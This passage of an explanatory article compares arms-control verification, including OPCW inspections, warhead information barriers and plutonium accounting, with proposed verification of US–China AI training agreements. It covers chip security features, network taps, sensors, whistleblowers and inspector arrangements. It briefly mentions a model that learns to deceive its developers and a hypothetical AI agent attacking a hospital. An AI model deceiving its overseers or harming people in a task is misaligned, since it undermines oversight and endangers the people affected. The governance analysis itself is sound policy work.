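The annex is unusually specific about leaks. The head of the organisation must investigate them, can punish staff and, in serious cases, can waive their immunity so that a national court could try them. A special commission considers disputes in which a country may be responsible. But the organisation is not liable for its employees' breaches, so a company whose valuable process was leaked could not claim compensation from it.

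In 2020 an OPCW inquiry found that two former officials had breached confidentiality over an investigation into a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The dispute was about the organisation's conclusions, not industrial secrets. After thousands of inspections at chemical plants, there is no well-known case of an inspector passing a company's process to a competitor. This is fairly encouraging, though a theft could have gone undetected, and most of these plants had far less to hide than a leading AI developer.

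By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that countries had declared. Undeclared weapons were harder to find, and Syria's declaration turned out to be incomplete. No country is known to have used the treaty's strongest tool, a demand to inspect a suspected violator, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a similar demand in return.

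### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors watching a country dismantle its nuclear warheads would want to know that the warheads were real. But radiation measurements that can confirm this also reveal the design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements, keeps them inside and shows only a green or red light.

The inspectors could come from the rival state or from the IAEA. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated an inspection device to Russian visitors at Los Alamos, using a secret plutonium part from a weapon. The device checked six properties, including whether the part contained more than a set mass of plutonium, and the visitors saw only pass-or-fail lights. A weakness is that a plain lump of plutonium with the right properties would also pass.

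In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a stricter test in *Nature*, which compares an object with a real warhead without recording the design. Inspectors fire neutrons through each object and count how many reach detectors on the other side. Suppose 300 neutrons should reach one of the detectors if the object is a real warhead. The host secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts, so that the total is 1,000. It does the same for every other detector, each with a different secret number. If the object matches, the inspectors see about 1,000 everywhere and learn nothing about its shape. If 450 neutrons reach the first detector, they see 1,150 there.

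The host could try to cheat by loading 550 counts to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the real warhead and which goes behind the object they are testing. A fake has at best a 50% chance of passing each round, and about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten rounds. Researchers have since tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes.

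No treaty has used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead, so nobody knows how well one would withstand a determined attempt to cheat. There is also no agreed remedy for a leak. The host mainly protects itself by inspecting the device before use and keeping it afterwards, which gives the other side reason to worry about tampering.

AI verifiers have an easier task than warhead inspectors in one way, because they can compare hashes to check whether two files match without revealing either file. Their harder problem, which warhead inspectors share, is knowing that the reference is genuine. Inspectors could pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty. Similarly, an AI verifier would want to take its reference from a model the developer is actually using.

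### Weights are harder to control than plutonium

Inspectors can check for missing plutonium by adding up what a plant had and received, subtracting what it shipped, and comparing the result with what is still there. The method is imprecise at large plants. Rokkasho in Japan was designed to separate eight tonnes of plutonium a year, and a 1% measurement error on that amount would be 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so the error would cover about ten bombs' worth. This kind of accounting can't detect the theft of model weights at all, because copying them leaves the originals unchanged and creates no shortfall.

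Baker and colleagues base their proposal on accounting for what large groups of AI chips have done, because hardware is the part of AI that can be counted. Chips are harder to hide than files, but better chips and training methods reduce the amount of hardware needed to train a given model every year, whereas a bomb still needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1945. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could permanently keep a particular ability out of reach, but they think it could give countries time to understand new abilities and prepare defences.

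A leak of the weights would also do a different kind of damage from a leaked photograph of a warhead, because anyone who copies the weights has the model itself. On the other hand, a training method may lose most of its value in months, while a warhead's design can stay sensitive for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, took more than four years to enter into force after countries began signing it, and AI developers would release several generations of models in that time.

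An opponent could also use declarations to choose targets. Baker and colleagues note that a similar risk did not stop the US and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. That precedent has been less reassuring since June 2025, when Israel and the US bombed Iranian enrichment plants that the IAEA had been inspecting. But both countries already knew where the plants were, and a very large data centre is hard to hide from satellites.

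The US probably has more to lose from a leak than China does. Some leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so American researchers can test those models without an inspection. They would still need access to unpublished checkpoints and the training records.

### Six layers of verification

In a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four parts. A verifier has to confirm that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts.

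| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | What the other side might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of the programs and data they used | The signed records; the weights stay protected if the chips are secure | A rival's chips may have back doors |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and look for undeclared work | The result only, unless someone has corrupted the device | The strongest version requires redesigned hardware |
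| Physical sensors | Power use shows that the chips did more work than the developer declared | Power readings, and the results of re-running segments | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the violation | What the employee chooses to say | The state can threaten employees |
| Interviews | Employees contradict each other or give something away | What the employees let slip | Well-prepared employees may lie successfully |
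| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages expose it | Whatever the spies can get, possibly including weights | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

None of the first five layers requires a person from the other side to see the weights, but the first three need machines that handle the weights. A network tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the tap has the key, so a rigged tap could collect pieces of the model. Physical sensors can only show how much work the chips did, so a trusted cluster has to re-run parts of the training to check what the work was.

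Whistleblower programmes and interviews don't require access to the weights, and states could use them soon. They put training methods at greater risk, because an employee can explain a method in a minute. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to narrow, agreed questions.

Secure chips would provide the most detailed evidence, but they may be the hardest to get right. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related security technology from Intel and AMD. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, though precise measurements might require millions of these devices.

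A regime is limited by its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat can choose the violation least likely to be caught. If a verifier had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would do better to build the data centre. Several layers of verification help if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5% chance of catching it. But the same security service could intimidate whistleblowers, coach interviewees and catch foreign spies, so the three layers that rely on people may well fail together.

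Baker and colleagues list 287 people outside Microsoft who contributed to GPT-4, and 1,254 who contributed to Google's first Gemini models. A secret shared by that many people would be hard to keep, but a government could use a smaller group of carefully chosen people. It may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

The proposal covers work that uses thousands of chips for months, so a small violation could go undetected within the margin of error. An agreement on total computation would therefore be much easier to verify than a promise that no model had ever learned to deceive its developers.

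### Who should do the inspecting

A neutral organisation has less reason than a rival government to steal secrets. But Baker and colleagues warn that it might take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of finding them itself. Neutral experts would also be scarce, since most people who can judge a reinforcement learning run have worked for a developer or hope to. A rival state could still bribe an inspector from a neutral country.

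Paired inspectors are faster to organise. Since the early 1990s, Brazilian inspectors have checked Argentina's nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors have checked Brazil's, through a joint agency. Each side has a reason to behave, because it could lose access to the other's sites if it doesn't. This arrangement would work well for counting chips or checking a data centre for hidden rooms, but poorly for reading training code, because the inspectors best able to understand the code would also be the most useful to a competitor.

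Devices are the best choice for the weights, provided both sides can trust them. The verifier worries that the host will tamper with a device, and the host worries that the device contains a transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple design that both sides examine and perhaps develop together. The two sides would also need seals and random inspections.

Some checks will still need human judgement. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer auditors so that they cannot pass on what they learn. This is slightly less unreasonable than it would be for warhead designs, because a training method can go out of date in a few months, but few qualified people would accept it. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. A sensible division would have paired inspectors check the hardware,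 devices handle the weights, and people from neutral countries interview employees.

### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but as of the end of November 2026 they do not appear to have taken up verification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to a summit in Beijing in May. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese government announced the same arrangement but called it an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any mechanism for verification or enforcement.

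Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the United States and China would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had recommended something similar in July. Sharing methods could prepare the two sides for inspection, because they would have to agree on a list of tests before a sealed computer could run them.

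Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this commitment did not appear in any written statement. It would be very hard to verify anyway, because a model's weights and training records can't show whether an officer approved an attack.

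The incident channel would also raise the problem of secrecy. If one of China's AI agents accidentally attacked an American hospital, the US would want to see the rollouts before believing it was an accident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said the channel's durability would depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information.

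A binding agreement looks distant. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, his government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

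Researchers have gone much further than the governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the US and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the countries don't trust each other. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They discuss checks based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and call for research that both countries can trust. The two governments could start that research before agreeing on any limits, for example by letting each other's engineers try to break a network tap connected to a public model.
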